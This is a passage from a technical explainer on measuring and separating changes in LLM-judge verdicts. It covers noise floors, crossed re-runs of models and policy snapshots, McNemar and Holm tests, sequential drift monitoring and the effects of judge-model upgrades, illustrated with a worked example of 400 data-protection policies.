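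One of Yorke's comparisons kept the model and changed the instructions, telling the judge to put accuracy first. The outcome changed on 26.9 percent of the requests. The two noise floors averaged about 20 percent, so the excess was 6.7 points, and three-quarters of the apparent effect was noise. By the same calculation, if A and B diverge on 60 of the 400 policies and their noise floors are 4 and 8 percent, noise alone would produce about 24 divergences, leaving an excess of 36 policies, or 9 percent. This calculation doesn't show which 36 policies those are, so the group still has to repeat the runs for individual policies.

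### Two ways to misread repeat runs

The first mistake is to treat a single divergence on a case as an established difference. If A and B each have an 80 percent chance of returning "meets" on each of 40 borderline policies, one run of each model will diverge on about 13. If the group then runs each model once more on those 13, only about four will diverge again. The other nine will appear resolved.

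This becomes a serious problem if the group changes something between runs. If it rewords the prompt, re-runs the 13 policies and sees nine divergences disappear, it may conclude that the new wording fixed them, when as many would have disappeared with the old wording. The first-run agreement between A and B on the 27 borderline policies is just as misleading, because about nine of those would diverge on a fresh run.

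To avoid this, the group should use the original runs only to choose which policies to examine, and judge their stability from fresh runs of both models. It should also re-run a random sample of the policies on which the models agreed. Yorke similarly measured the strength of each preference in a run that was not used to count the changes, and Rao and Callison-Burch repeated a random tenth of the submissions they had judged, 106 in all.

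The second mistake is to use a noise estimate that includes a change of configuration. Besides the 5.4 percent, Lee reports that in an earlier check at least 9 of one model's 294 answers, or 3.1 percent, were scored differently the second time. But Lee notes that the output length limit had changed between those two runs, so using 3.1 percent as a noise floor would count the effect of the new limit as chance. Even the 5.4 percent may include more than randomness inside the models, because the requests went through OpenRouter and may have reached different hosts.

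A long gap between runs creates the same doubt. Before the main experiment, Yorke repeated a May run in August under an unpinned model name, and 20.0 percent of the outcomes changed. Same-day runs in October differed at a similar rate, which suggests that the earlier changes were mostly run-to-run variation, but the earlier pair alone could not have shown this. An inflated noise floor makes real differences between two models look like noise, and some of those differences may be defects. The error is easy to overlook because it makes the analysis seem cautious.

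### Errors that more runs do not reduce

Running the same judge again averages out only one kind of error. Messing's framework, called total evaluation error, treats an average score as the product of several choices, each of which could have been made differently: the cases, the wording of the prompt, the judge model, the temperature and the individual run. Leaving out temperature and the terms for combinations of factors, the variance of the average is

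C/N + P/V + J/M + E/(N × V × M × R)

C, P, J and E are the variances due to the cases, the prompt wordings, the judges and the repeat runs. N, V and M are the numbers of cases, wordings and judges, and R is the number of runs of each combination. With 400 policies, one prompt, one judge and ten runs, the group divides E by 4,000 but P and J only by 1. Another hundred runs would still leave P and J divided by 1.

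Messing estimated these shares for a safety benchmark by having three judges score 141 answers from four chatbots. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance of the average score. Another 16.7 percent came from judges being unusually strict or lenient on particular answers, and 12.4 percent from judges reacting differently to the same wording. Wording by itself and variation between repeat runs each contributed less than 0.5 percent. Using three judges and three wordings, with no repeats, would cut the standard error of the average by 49 percent at nine times the cost of a single pass. Adding more wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5 percent, at 120 times the cost. In Messing's safety and ideology examples, the usual standard error, which ignores these choices, was 53 to 70 percent too small.

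Repeats are still useful for the 400 policies, because Messing's shares describe an average. For individual answers, the variation between runs was large and shrank only when Messing averaged over many of them. The small effect of wording should also be read with caution, because Messing's wordings all kept the same criteria and answer format and so were much closer together than Yorke's sets of instructions. When Yagubyan reworded a prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases tested. The group's money is better spent on a second judge and a second wording if it wants to publish the share of organisations that meet the criterion, but it needs more runs to find out whether one bank's verdict is settled.

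High agreement between runs can also be an illusion. If 95 percent of the policies meet the criterion, two judges that assigned their labels at random in that proportion would both return "meets" 90.25 percent of the time and "does not meet" 0.25 percent of the time. As Haldar and Hockenmaier calculate, they would agree on 90.5 percent of the cases without reading any of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

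κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If two runs of model A each return "does not meet" for 20 of the 400 policies and agree on 372 policies in all, they agree 93 percent of the time. Chance alone would produce 90.5 percent agreement, so kappa is only (0.93 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.26. It is low because only six of the 20 policies that failed in the first run failed again in the second.

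Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) applied this correction to 21 judges from nine providers in *Reliability without Validity*, a study of about 541,000 judgments. On the benchmark MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was 33 to 41 percentage points lower than its raw agreement rate. Some judges also moved up to 14 places in the ranking from one benchmark to another.

Kappa does not detect bias, however. Norman and colleagues found two judges in commercial use whose repeat runs agreed almost perfectly, with a test–retest reliability above 0.95, but which had a severe bias based on the position of the answers. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable but useless. Detecting this bias requires swapping the answers, because rerunning the judge with the same order would give the same result.

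The judges in *LLM Judges as Raters* had a similar fault. For nine of the twelve, a single run reached a reliability of 0.80, a common threshold for good agreement. Yet each was too strict or too lenient in its own way, and changing the temperature hardly affected this. Averaging more runs would only have given a more precise estimate of the wrong score. Different judges can also share an error. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the most confident mistakes made by Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without reasoning. On those cases, 96 percent of the LLM judges' verdicts matched Jev's answer, compared with about 50 percent expected if their mistakes were independent.

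## Changing the model and the date one at a time

Repeat runs show how consistent each judge is, but not why model A's March verdicts differ from model B's September verdicts. The group needs the crossed re-run to explain that difference. It adds the two combinations the group skipped: model A on the September copies and model B on the March copies. Each combination of a model and a snapshot is called a cell.

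Suppose the group judges each of the 400 policies ten times in each cell, which takes 16,000 calls, and keeps the majority verdict. No policy in this example splits five to five. (One that did would have no majority verdict and would stay unmeasured.) The number of policies with the verdict "meets" is then:

| | March copies | September copies | Effect of the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 200 (50%) | 220 (55%) | +5 points |
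| Model B | 168 (42%) | 196 (49%) | +7 points |
| Effect of the model | −8 points | −6 points | |

Model B is clearly stricter than model A on the same texts, but clearly more of the September texts pass with either model, so the two changes nearly cancel. Without the crossed re-run, the group would have only the 200 from model A in March and the 196 from model B in September, a fall of 1 point, and could easily conclude that little had changed.

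### Averages and interaction

The group can get from the first cell to the last by changing the model first (−8 points, then +7) or the date first (+5, then −6). Averaged over the two routes, the effect of the model is −7 points and the effect of the date is +6. These averages always add up to the overall change, in this case −1, because the steps in each route add up to it.

Demographers have long split differences in this way. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) describes a method that the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955. One country can have a higher death rate than another because people of the same age die more often there, or because more of its people are old. Kitagawa's two-part version measures the effect of each factor while holding the other at the average of the two countries. In the policy example, the models correspond to the death rates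 at each age and the snapshots to the populations.

Kitagawa's three-part version adds an interaction term, which measures how much the effect of one change depends on the other. The date effect is 7 points under model B and 5 under model A, so the interaction is +2. The two model effects give the same number, since −6 is 2 more than −8. Starting from the first cell, the total change is −8 + 5 + 2 = −1.

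The group should publish all four effects, because an average can hide a large interaction. If model B were 8 points stricter than A on the March copies and 8 points more lenient on the September copies, the average model effect would be zero.

The same averaging works with more than two changes. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) splits a change in a model's performance among several causes using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages each cause's effect over every order in which the changes could have happened. The shares add up to the total, and anything that did not change gets a share of zero. But the number of cells and orders grows quickly with each added change. If the group had also reworded its prompt between March and September, it would need eight cells and would have to average over six orders.

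### Keeping everything else the same

A crossed re-run separates the effect of the model from the effect of the date only if nothing else changes with them. The group should use the same prompt and parser in all four cells, and the same settings as far as both models allow. It should also mix the calls from the four cells over the same few days, so that an outage does not affect only one cell.

The current date is easy to miss because many open models come with a chat template, code that formats each request and often writes today's date into the system prompt. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) tested the effect of this date on six models across four benchmarks. They used questions whose answers do not depend on the date, and a setup in which repeating a run with the same date reproduced every answer exactly. Changing the date to another between 2024 and 2026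 switched a median of 6.6 percent of the answers between right and wrong, and moving it by a single day switched 4.3 percent. The scores hardly changed, because most of the switches cancelled out. The date also affected the verdicts of an LLM judge, and none of the eleven evaluation packages they examined held the date constant by default.

If the group used its stored March runs for one half of the table and new runs for the other half, the date in the system prompt would change along with the snapshot. Some of the "date effect" could then come from the prompt rather than from rewritten policies. The group should therefore use the same prompt date in all four cells and log it. If a provider inserts the date and the group can't control it, the next best option is to run all four cells on the same day.

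### What the patterns of verdicts show

The totals don't show which policies changed. For that, the group writes down the four verdicts for each policy in a fixed order: A on March, A on September, B on March, B on September. With 1 for "meets" and 0 for "does not meet", the 400 policies give these patterns:

| Pattern | Policies | What goes with "meets" |
|---|---|---|
| 0101 | 22 | the September text, with either model |
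| 1010 | 2 | the March text, with either model |
| 1100 | 34 | model A, on either text |
| 0011 | 2 | model B, on either text |
| 0001 | 8 | model B and the September text together |
| 1111 | 164 | every cell |
| 0000 | 168 | no cell |

The first and last digits are the two verdicts the group had before the crossed re-run. They differ for 68 policies, of which 32 went up to "meets" and 36 went down. The verdict depends only on the text for 24 of the 68, and only on the model for another 36.

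The remaining eight policies account for the whole interaction, since 8 out of 400 is 2 percent. A policy could end up in this group if its deadline for telling customers changed from "promptly" in the March text to "within three days" in the September text. If model B treats three days as 72 hours and model A does not, only model B on the September text will return "meets". This divergence can't be attributed to the model or the date alone, because neither change would have been enough without the other.

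A pattern narrows down the possible causes, but the final labels need more evidence. Pattern 1100 doesn't show which model interprets the policy correctly, and with pattern 0101 somebody still has to find the changed sentence. Pattern 0011 could mean that model B interprets the policy better than model A, interprets it worse, or uses information about the organisation from its training data.

Four verdicts can form sixteen patterns, and a real batch would probably contain more than the seven here. One to look for is 0100, which could mean that the organisation added a proper 72-hour promise that model A detected and model B missed. The original and new verdicts are both "does not meet", so a list of divergences would omit this policy, even though its text changed and one model got it wrong.

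As with repeat runs, a steady total can hide many changed verdicts. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, compared two versions of the small open model Llama on 2,000 exam questions, with ten runs per question. The newer version scored 1.6 points higher. By a measure borrowed from clinical psychology, which asks whether a patient has changed by more than the imprecision of the test would explain, 11.0 percent of the questions had improved and 10.3 percent had got worse. (Other counts in the paper imply about 16 and 14 percent, but the movements in the two directions are again of similar size.)

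Cacioli also found that a single run of each version at temperature 0 would have missed 42 percent of the reliable changes, and that a quarter of the changes it flagged were not reliable. This is a good reason to do ten runs per cell and to keep the vote splits, since a policy that goes from ten votes for "meets" to six shows no change in its pattern.

### Testing whether a difference could be chance

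Model B passes 32 fewer of the March policies than model A. To test whether this could be chance, the group should set aside the 364 policies where the models agree and look only at the 36 where they differ. If neither model were stricter overall, each of these would be equally likely to go either way. But 34 went from "meets" under model A to "does not meet" under model B, and only two went the other way.

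The statistician Quinn McNemar turned this idea into a test in 1947. If *b* cases changed in one direction and *c* in the other, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

Values above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time. For the model change on the March copies, the statistic is (34 − 2)² / 36, or 28.4. For the end-to-end comparison, it is (36 − 32)² / 68, or 0.24.

| Comparison | Changed to "meets" | Changed to "does not meet" | McNemar's statistic | Exact probability |
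|---|---|---|---|---|
| End to end | 32 | 36 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Model, March copies | 2 | 34 | 28.4 | below 0.0001 |
| Model, September copies | 10 | 34 | 13.1 | 0.0004 |
| Date, model A | 22 | 2 | 16.7 | below 0.0001 |
| Date, model B | 30 | 2 | 24.5 | below 0.0001 |

The last column gives the chance that fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the changed cases did, in either direction. This probability is more reliable than the statistic when few cases changed. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use an exact test of this kind to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. Their test checks only for a decline, because compression is not expected to improve a model. A new judge can be stricter or more lenient, so the group needs the two-sided version.

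The end-to-end statistic is low because McNemar's test measures whether changes lean in one direction, and the 68 changed verdicts split almost evenly. Kübler and colleagues saw the same effect when they tested compressed versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 25,000 questions. One version changed the score on 8.7 percent of the questions with no loss of accuracy. Another changed 9.0 percent, but its accuracy fell by 0.8 points, and the test gave this about a 1 in 60,000 probability of happening by chance. Judging whether 68 changes are more than two noisy models would produce anyway requires the noise floors.

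When Yorke's judge had to answer with a label alone, the total score fell by only about 4 points, but the share of outcomes that changed was 28.2 points above the noise floor. Yorke therefore recommends reporting the total and the individual outcomes together.

McNemar's test needs both verdicts for every case. If the group had kept only the totals of 200 and 168, it would have had to treat them as results from two unrelated sets of policies. The standard error of the difference would then have been about 3.5 points instead of 1.5, and a clear result would have become marginal. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), which used a language model to judge generated code, had this problem. The study ran its evaluation twice on 421 questions but had not kept the first run's verdicts for each question. One model's score rose by 0.14 points between the runs, and the study could only place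 the true change between −2.4 and +2.7 points.

The test also assumes that the cases are independent. If 20 of the 34 policies belong to subsidiaries that copied the same text from their parent company, model B may have made a single decision 20 times. The group should then count those 20 as one case.

### Correcting for several tests

The crossed re-run lets the group test five comparisons and the interaction. All eight policies that contribute to the interaction lean in the same direction, which has a probability of 0.008 by the same coin-toss reasoning. If nothing had really changed and the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 26 percent.

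The simplest remedy is Bonferroni's correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With six tests, a probability must be below 0.05 / 6, or 0.0083. Holm's correction gives the same protection but misses fewer real effects. It sorts the probabilities from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 / 6, the second with 0.05 / 5, and so on, stopping at the first failure. The four model and date effects pass easily. The interaction, which is fifth, also passes because its threshold is only 0.025, but the end-to-end change fails. If seven policies had contributed to the interaction instead of eight, its probability would have been 0.016, which passes Holm's correction but not Bonferroni's. Both corrections remain valid when tests overlap, as they do here because each cell appears in several comparisons.

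Correcting for multiple comparisons can change a study's conclusions. Yang and colleagues made 18 comparisons between neighbouring judges, either two sizes of Qwen3 or two successive releases of MiniMax. Only two remained significant after Holm's correction, both between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next size up. Zahran and colleagues corrected for 24 combinations of model and benchmark. One model lost 12.5 points on a set of 96 questions when given an ordinary date, and even that drop was not significant.

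The group has to decide which tests to run before it sees the verdicts. If it sees in the results that banks seem to have changed a lot and then tests only the banks, the real number of tests includes those it would have run on other industries if they had stood out.

If the group applies several criteria to each policy, it may want one overall answer to whether model B is stricter than A. Kübler and colleagues propose three ways of combining benchmarks. The first pools all the changed cases, which works best when a model has shifted a little on every benchmark. The second uses the benchmark with the largest drop, and the third, Fisher's method, combines the separate probabilities. All three methods assume that the benchmarks contain different cases. Applying several criteria to the same 400 policies breaks that assumption, because one badly formatted document can change all its verdicts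 at once, so Holm's correction is safer.

### When a cell is missing

If model A or the March copies are gone, one of the four cells stays empty. The other three are enough to split the overall change into two parts if the group saved model A's original verdicts.

| | Model A is gone | March copies are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Missing cell | A on September | B on March |
| Model effect | −8 points (March copies) | −6 points (September copies) |
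| Date effect | +7 points (model B) | +5 points (model A) |
| Total | −1 point | −1 point |
| The eight 0001 policies seem to follow | the date | the model |

Both splits are correct, but they measure slightly different things, and neither shows the interaction. They differ because of the eight policies with pattern 0001. Without model A's September verdicts, these policies become 0?01, as do the 22 policies with pattern 0101, so all 30 seem to have changed because of the text. Without model B's March verdicts, they become 00?1, as do the two policies with pattern 0011, so the same eight seem to have changed because of the model. The group should therefore say which cell is missing and not present −8 or −6 as "the" effect of the model.

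If only the two end points remain, the group can't separate the model effect from the date effect. It knows that they add up to −1, but −7 and +6 fit this just as well as 0 and −1, or −40 and +39. More runs would only measure the −1 more precisely. Engineers call this confounding. NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, explains how it arises when an experiment leaves out some combinations of its factors to save money. The number calculated for one effect is then the sum of two, and it is useful only if there are good grounds to believe the other is small. The group could assume that the policies hardly changed in six months, but that would assume the answer to its own question.

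Stored hashes offer one way to separate the two changes, one policy at a time. If they show that an organisation's file was identical in March and September, then model B's September verdict is also its verdict on the March text, and any divergence on that policy can't come from a change in the file. This also saves money in a full crossed re-run, since an unchanged file needs only one set of ten runs per model.

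A cell can also be filled in but wrong if the provider has changed the model behind A's name. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports measurements of how strongly a pinned GPT-4o version's judgments were coupled to an agent's preferences. In May 2026 the average over eight repetitions was 1.18. In June, with the same protocol and model name, all eight repetitions gave exactly zero. The researchers consider a silent update the only plausible explanation, but a software fault could also produce these zeros, and this is a single case. To guard against either problem, the group should rerun model A on the March copies alongside the September ones. If the new March verdicts differ from the stored ones by more than the noise floor, the September cell is not a valid result for the original model A.

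### A cheaper method for continuous judging

A crossed re-run takes too many calls to repeat every week. Suppose the group starts judging new and updated policies as they come in, and after a few months the share that meets the criterion begins to fall. The group needs to know whether the policies are getting worse or the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to find out with fewer calls. Li developed it for companies whose judge scores the answers of a chatbot or similar product, but the group can apply it to incoming policies instead.

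The method relies on human-labelled reference cases, 200 in Li's main setup. Before monitoring begins, the original judge scores all of them, and the software records the average gap between its scores and the human labels. From then on, after every five incoming items, the current judge rescores one reference case picked at random. With scores and labels between 0 and 1, the software converts each result into

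g = (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2

A value of 0.5 means that the judge matched the label, and lower values mean that it was harsher.

To decide whether the gap has moved, Li uses a sequential test that works like a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1. At every rescoring, it multiplies the stake by

1 + λ × (baseline − g)

where the baseline is the original average of g, and λ is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier results. This version bets that the judge has become harsher. A second copy with the sign reversed bets that it has become more lenient.

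For example, take a yes-or-no criterion with a baseline of 0.5 and λ = 1. If the judge returns "does not meet" for a policy that people labelled "meets", g is 0 and the stake is multiplied by 1.5. The opposite error multiplies it by 0.5, and a match leaves it unchanged. If the judge makes both errors equally often, as it did at the start, the average multiplier is 1 and the stake doesn't tend to grow. If it now makes only the first error, eight of them multiply the stake by about 26.

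Ville's inequality limits the chance that a stake in a fair game will ever reach a given multiple of its starting value. The chance of ever reaching 20 times that value is at most 1 in 20. When one criterion is tested in two directions, setting the alarm at 20 times the starting stake therefore keeps the risk of ever raising a false alarm at or below 10 percent, even if somebody checks the stake after each case for years.

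An ordinary test does not have this property. Li says the industry commonly recalculates a z-test on the most recent results whenever a new one arrives, with a 5 percent chance of error each time, and these chances add up. On streams where nothing had changed, this rolling z-test raised a false alarm 75 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for the betting test on the same data.

Another sequential test watches the incoming items. A cheap model scores all of them and the main judge scores a random sample, 30 percent in Li's main setup. This test raises an alarm if the average score for any topic and criterion appears to have dropped more than 0.05 below its normal level. The guard-window rule then combines the two alarms:

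- If neither test raises an alarm, the result is "none".
- If the reference cases raise an alarm, before the incoming items do or at most W items afterwards, the result is "judge".
- If the incoming items raise an alarm and the reference cases do not follow within W items, the result is "system", meaning that the product has changed.

### Why only the judge can move the reference cases

In Li's proof, the result of a rescoring depends on the text of the reference case, its human label and the current judge. The text and label are frozen, and the calculation doesn't use incoming items, so changes in the incoming policies don't affect how the gap on the reference cases behaves. A false "judge" result therefore requires a false alarm from the betting test, and the chance of that is at most 10 percent, whatever the width of the window. A genuine alarm could come from a new model, a reworded prompt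 or even a new date in the system prompt.

A harsher judge can still be mistaken for a decline in the product. It also lowers the scores of incoming items, and the alarm for those items may come first. If the alarm for the reference cases does not follow within W items, the rule wrongly attributes the drop to the product. A wider window or more frequent rescoring makes this error rarer, but a wider window also delays detection of a real decline in the product.

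Li tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 scored chatbot answers. In one experiment the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash after 300 items, and the method reported "judge" in 60 of 60 runs. This is good evidence that the method can detect a subtle change, but weak evidence that it can tell a change in the judge from a change in the system. As Li points out, the new judge was more lenient and the test on the incoming items reacts only to falling scores, so a wrong "system" result was hardly possible. The result also depended on the number of rescorings. With 50 reference cases and one rescoring every 20 items, the method found the change in only four of 60 runs.

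The harder experiment kept the model but gave it a stricter prompt, which lowered the scores and could set off both alarms. The product also got worse in half of the 120 runs. With a window of 300 items, the method returned "judge" in 110 runs and wrongly returned "system" in the other ten. With a window of 50, it made this error 29 times. When Li repeated the experiment on summaries of online posts, where the strict prompt had a larger effect, the wider window produced no errors.

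When both alarms sound within the window, the rule reports "judge" by design, because scores from a changed judge can't show whether the product has declined. Li counts this as correct, but in 53 of the 110 runs the product had declined and the result did not show it. After a "judge" result, the group should therefore have the old judge, if it is still available, rescore some recent items. When only the product declined, the method detected this in 41 of 60 runs, missed it in 17 and wrongly reported "judge" in two.

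Li's main setup costs about 64 percent as much as having the main judge score every item. But after the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the alarm typically took 498 items to go off, which is more than the group's batch of 400 policies. The method suits a steady stream of judgments. If the group knows it will switch models, it can first run both on the reference cases, as in the compatibility test that Zhang and Yang propose.

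The method also uses only averages, so it can't show which verdicts changed, and it can miss changes that cancel out. In Li's data, the two Gemini judges gave different correctness scores to 30 percent of the answers, but the average moved by less than 0.01. The reference test also pools all topics, so it is less likely to detect a change in the judge that affects only one topic, such as insurance companies.

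A further problem is that noise in the judge's scores can cause a false alarm. Li's proof treats the baseline as exact because the software stores the original judge's scores. But if that judge would give slightly different scores on a second pass, the stored average is only an estimate of its usual average. A betting test that runs for long enough can detect the small difference between the two and report a change when the judge hasn't changed. Averaging ten passes over the reference cases before monitoring starts would make this much less likely.

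Human labels can also go out of date when the standard itself changes. If an organisation only rewrites its policy, the frozen copy still deserves the label it got. But suppose a regulator announces that "we aim to inform customers within 72 hours" counts as a commitment, and the group adds this to its prompt. The judge will start to pass policies that people had labelled "does not meet", and the reference cases will trigger an alarm. The alarm is correct that the judge and the labels disagree more than before, but the labels are what is out of date. Li recommends relabelling the reference cases from time to time, after which the group has to measure the judge's baseline gap again.

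## What a new model version changes

In the crossed re-run, 36 of the 68 divergences depended only on the model. This shows what caused them, but not what to do about them. Model B may read the policies as model A did but apply a stricter standard. It may give more weight to different clauses, or it may no longer distinguish good policies from bad ones. Several research groups have changed only the judging model while keeping the cases, data and prompt fixed, and their results help to tell these possibilities apart.

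### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang describe the score *s* that one version of a judge gives a case as

s = g(w · z + b)

Here *z* is a list of the judge's assessments on separate criteria, *w* is the weight it gives to each, and *b* is an offset it adds to every case. The function *g* converts the result into a score, and a better result never gets a lower score. For a data-protection policy, *z* might include how definite the deadline is, whether it applies to customers and whether there are exceptions. A new version can change *b*, *w* or *g*.

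If only b changes, every case moves in the same direction and the ranking stays the same. A table that converts old scores into new ones can correct this change of origin.

If the weights change relative to one another, some cases change order. Suppose model A gives two policies a 6 each, and model B gives one a 4 and the other a 7. No conversion table can reproduce B's scores from A's, because it would have to convert 6 to both 4 and 7. The scores are comparable only if one model scores all the cases.

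If g becomes almost flat, nearly every case gets the same score, whatever the judge found in it. Conversion cannot undo this loss of resolution, so the group should not use the new version with that prompt.

Nobody can observe z or w directly, so the scores can show what kind of change took place but not which criterion gained weight. With yes-or-no verdicts, even the kind of change is hard to determine. A change of origin moves borderline cases in one direction, while a change of order can move them in both. On the March copies, 34 policies went from "meets" to "does not meet" and two went the other way, which looks mostly like a change of origin. But policies far from the borderline could have changed rank without changing their verdicts. To check this, the group would have to ask both models for numerical scores.

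### Three upgrades of open-weight models

Zhang and Yang fixed the exact weights of all six judges in their three upgrades. Human reviewers had rated the 348 machine-learning research proposals for soundness and checked them for defects. Of these proposals, 48 served as reference cases: 12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary.

| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
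| Average shift, reference cases | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
| Average shift, other proposals | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
| Separation of sound from flawed cases | 1.88 to 3.17 | 1.00 to 3.92 | 0.73 to 0.24 |
| Rank agreement, old with new | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Rank agreement, old with itself | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Rank agreement, new with itself | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

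The shifts and separations are in standard deviations. Rank agreement is Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two runs put every pair of proposals in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

Zhang and Yang class the Qwen upgrade as mainly a change of origin. They class the Gemma upgrade as a change of order, because large movements in opposite directions largely cancelled out, leaving an average shift on the other proposals so small that it could be due to chance. The new Gemma was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than the old one on the proposals that human reviewers had rated in the bottom third, and 0.43 standard deviations more lenient on those they had rated in the top third.

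The new Mistral gave identical scores 93 percent of the time, so its scores barely distinguished between proposals, but it could still tell sound proposals from flawed ones. When Zhang and Yang asked it to list defects without giving a score, it listed more for the flawed proposals than for the sound ones, which its predecessor had not done. Changing the temperature did not restore the spread of scores, but rewording the instructions without changing their meaning partly restored it. On 48 pieces of code, the same version was much more lenient than its predecessor but used the scale normally. The fault was therefore in the combination of model, prompt and task, and a test on code would have missed it.

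Changing the model version replaced between 37 and 59 percent of the proposals in the top 30 percent. Some of this turnover was run-to-run variation. Zhang and Yang ran all six judges a second time and estimated that the turnover exceeded that variation by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. The old Mistral's results varied so much between runs that a large part of its apparent disagreement with the new version was noise.

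### Newer versions are not reliably stricter or better

Newer judges are not consistently harsher, though teams planning an upgrade often expect them to be. The Qwen result is one counterexample, and *LLM Judges as Raters* found no consistent direction of change. Its preregistered comparison covered five version changes on 977 Portuguese essays, scored from 0 to 1,000.

| Version change | Shift in average score | Agreement with human scores |
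|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | higher |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | lower |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | slightly lower |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | higher |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | no clear change |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain, even after correcting for testing five pairs. Any changes to the hosting platform's software may also have contributed, along with the model weights, because all the judges ran on that one platform.

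Before collecting the data, the researcher predicted "silent drift", meaning that a new version would score more strictly or leniently while its agreement with human scores stayed the same. The prediction was wrong for four of the five pairs, because agreement was measured with weighted kappa, which falls when a judge moves away from the human average. Sonnet 4.5 scored the essays 56 points below the human scores on average, and Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below. The upgrade therefore made the judge clearly worse by kappa, but the correlation with human scores, which ignores such offsets, rose slightly from 0.51 to 0.53.

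Yang and colleagues call this problem "evaluator-replacement ambiguity". When a score changes after a switch of judge, the new judge may be more capable, have different biases, or do badly on a different part of the data, and overall accuracy does not show which. Their results also depended on the dataset. On LLMBar, which contains deliberately misleading pairs of answers, accuracy rose from 46 percent with the smallest Qwen3 model to 62 percent with the next size up. On PandaLM, the largest Qwen3 model was no more accurate than the smallest (77 and 78 percent). No judge they tested was best on all four datasets.

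The effect of a new model version can depend on the prompt as much as on the dataset. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had successive versions of several models grade how relevant a text passage was to a search query. One prompt asked directly for a grade from 0 to 3. The other had the model check how well the passage answered a list of questions, and software turned the results into a grade. On one test set, switching from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini lowered the share of grades that matched the human label from 56 to 36 percent with the first prompt, but raised it from 39 to 45 percent with the second.

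A model version that is more accurate overall can still introduce new errors. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched the human labels more often than version 3.1, but it misgraded 5.7 percent of the passages that the older version had graded correctly. The change from Llama 3 to 3.1 raised accuracy by more than half but still had a regression rate of 6.7 percent. Some of these errors may be noise. Yu and colleagues repeated the runs only for the Gemini Flash models, and they report the stability of the totals but not of the individual grades.

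Even if model B is more accurate than model A on the group's reference cases, some of its 34 stricter verdicts may be new errors.

### Giving both versions the same facts

Two versions might give different scores because one was trained on information that the other lacked. A newer judge's training data might include, for example, evidence that a method in a research proposal has since failed. If missing information were the cause, giving both versions the same facts should bring their scores closer together.

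Zhang and Yang tried this on 128 comparisons with the Qwen and Gemma pairs. They gave both versions a packet of five or six facts about each proposal, which a third model had extracted. As a control, they used placebo packets of similar length that contained only general statements about the field.

| Gap between versions, in standard deviations | No packet | Real facts | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
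| Qwen | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Gemma | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The real facts closed little of the gap, and the placebos closed at least as much. For Qwen, the placebo's effect was statistically significant. Adding a packet of this form seems to change the scores, whatever it contains. Without the placebo, Zhang and Yang could have concluded that a small part of the Qwen gap came from missing knowledge.

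Better information might still help. The extracted facts touched on only about 5 percent of the defects the human reviewers identified. Zhang and Yang also tried short lists of defects, which covered about 29 percent. The lists narrowed the gap for Qwen, but a preregistered repeat with the Mistral pair showed no such effect. Nobody has yet tested evidence packets written by experts.

The same control would work for the 400 policies. If the group suspects that model B has more information about certain companies, it can add a fact sheet to both models' prompts, but it should also run a version with irrelevant facts. Otherwise it can't tell whether the verdicts changed because of the information or because the prompt was longer.

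### Why correcting the average does not restore the verdicts

The usual remedy for a stricter judge is recalibration. The group has both models score some reference cases, fits a line

new score ≈ γ × old score + δ

and uses it to convert the old scores. Zhang and Yang fitted such a line on 24 reference cases and required it to explain at least two-thirds of the average gap on other proposals. It failed for both Qwen and Gemma. The old Gemma had given all the reference cases scores between 6 and 8, which is too narrow a range to fit a slope that also works for weaker and stronger proposals.

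A more representative sample helped with the average gap. A line fitted on 40 to 80 randomly chosen proposals typically explained 76 to 81 percent of that gap for Qwen. But even a line fitted on all the proposals reduced the spread of the individual gaps by less than 8 percent for either pair.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the older Nova Lite graded so strictly that, judged against the human scores, it wrongly failed 56 percent of all essays at a pass mark of 600 points and wrongly passed 1 percent. Using 100 human-scored essays to correct its average offset reduced the wrongful failures to 10 percent of all essays but raised the wrongful passes to 16 percent, so 26 percent were still misclassified.

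Whether recalibration is good enough depends on how people use the scores. In the same study, switching from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have made a cohort of students appear to decline by 133 points, and calibrating each version on 100 essays removed almost all of this false decline. This calibration would be adequate for a chart of yearly averages, but not for deciding whether an individual student's essay deserved to pass.

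### A compatibility test before the switch

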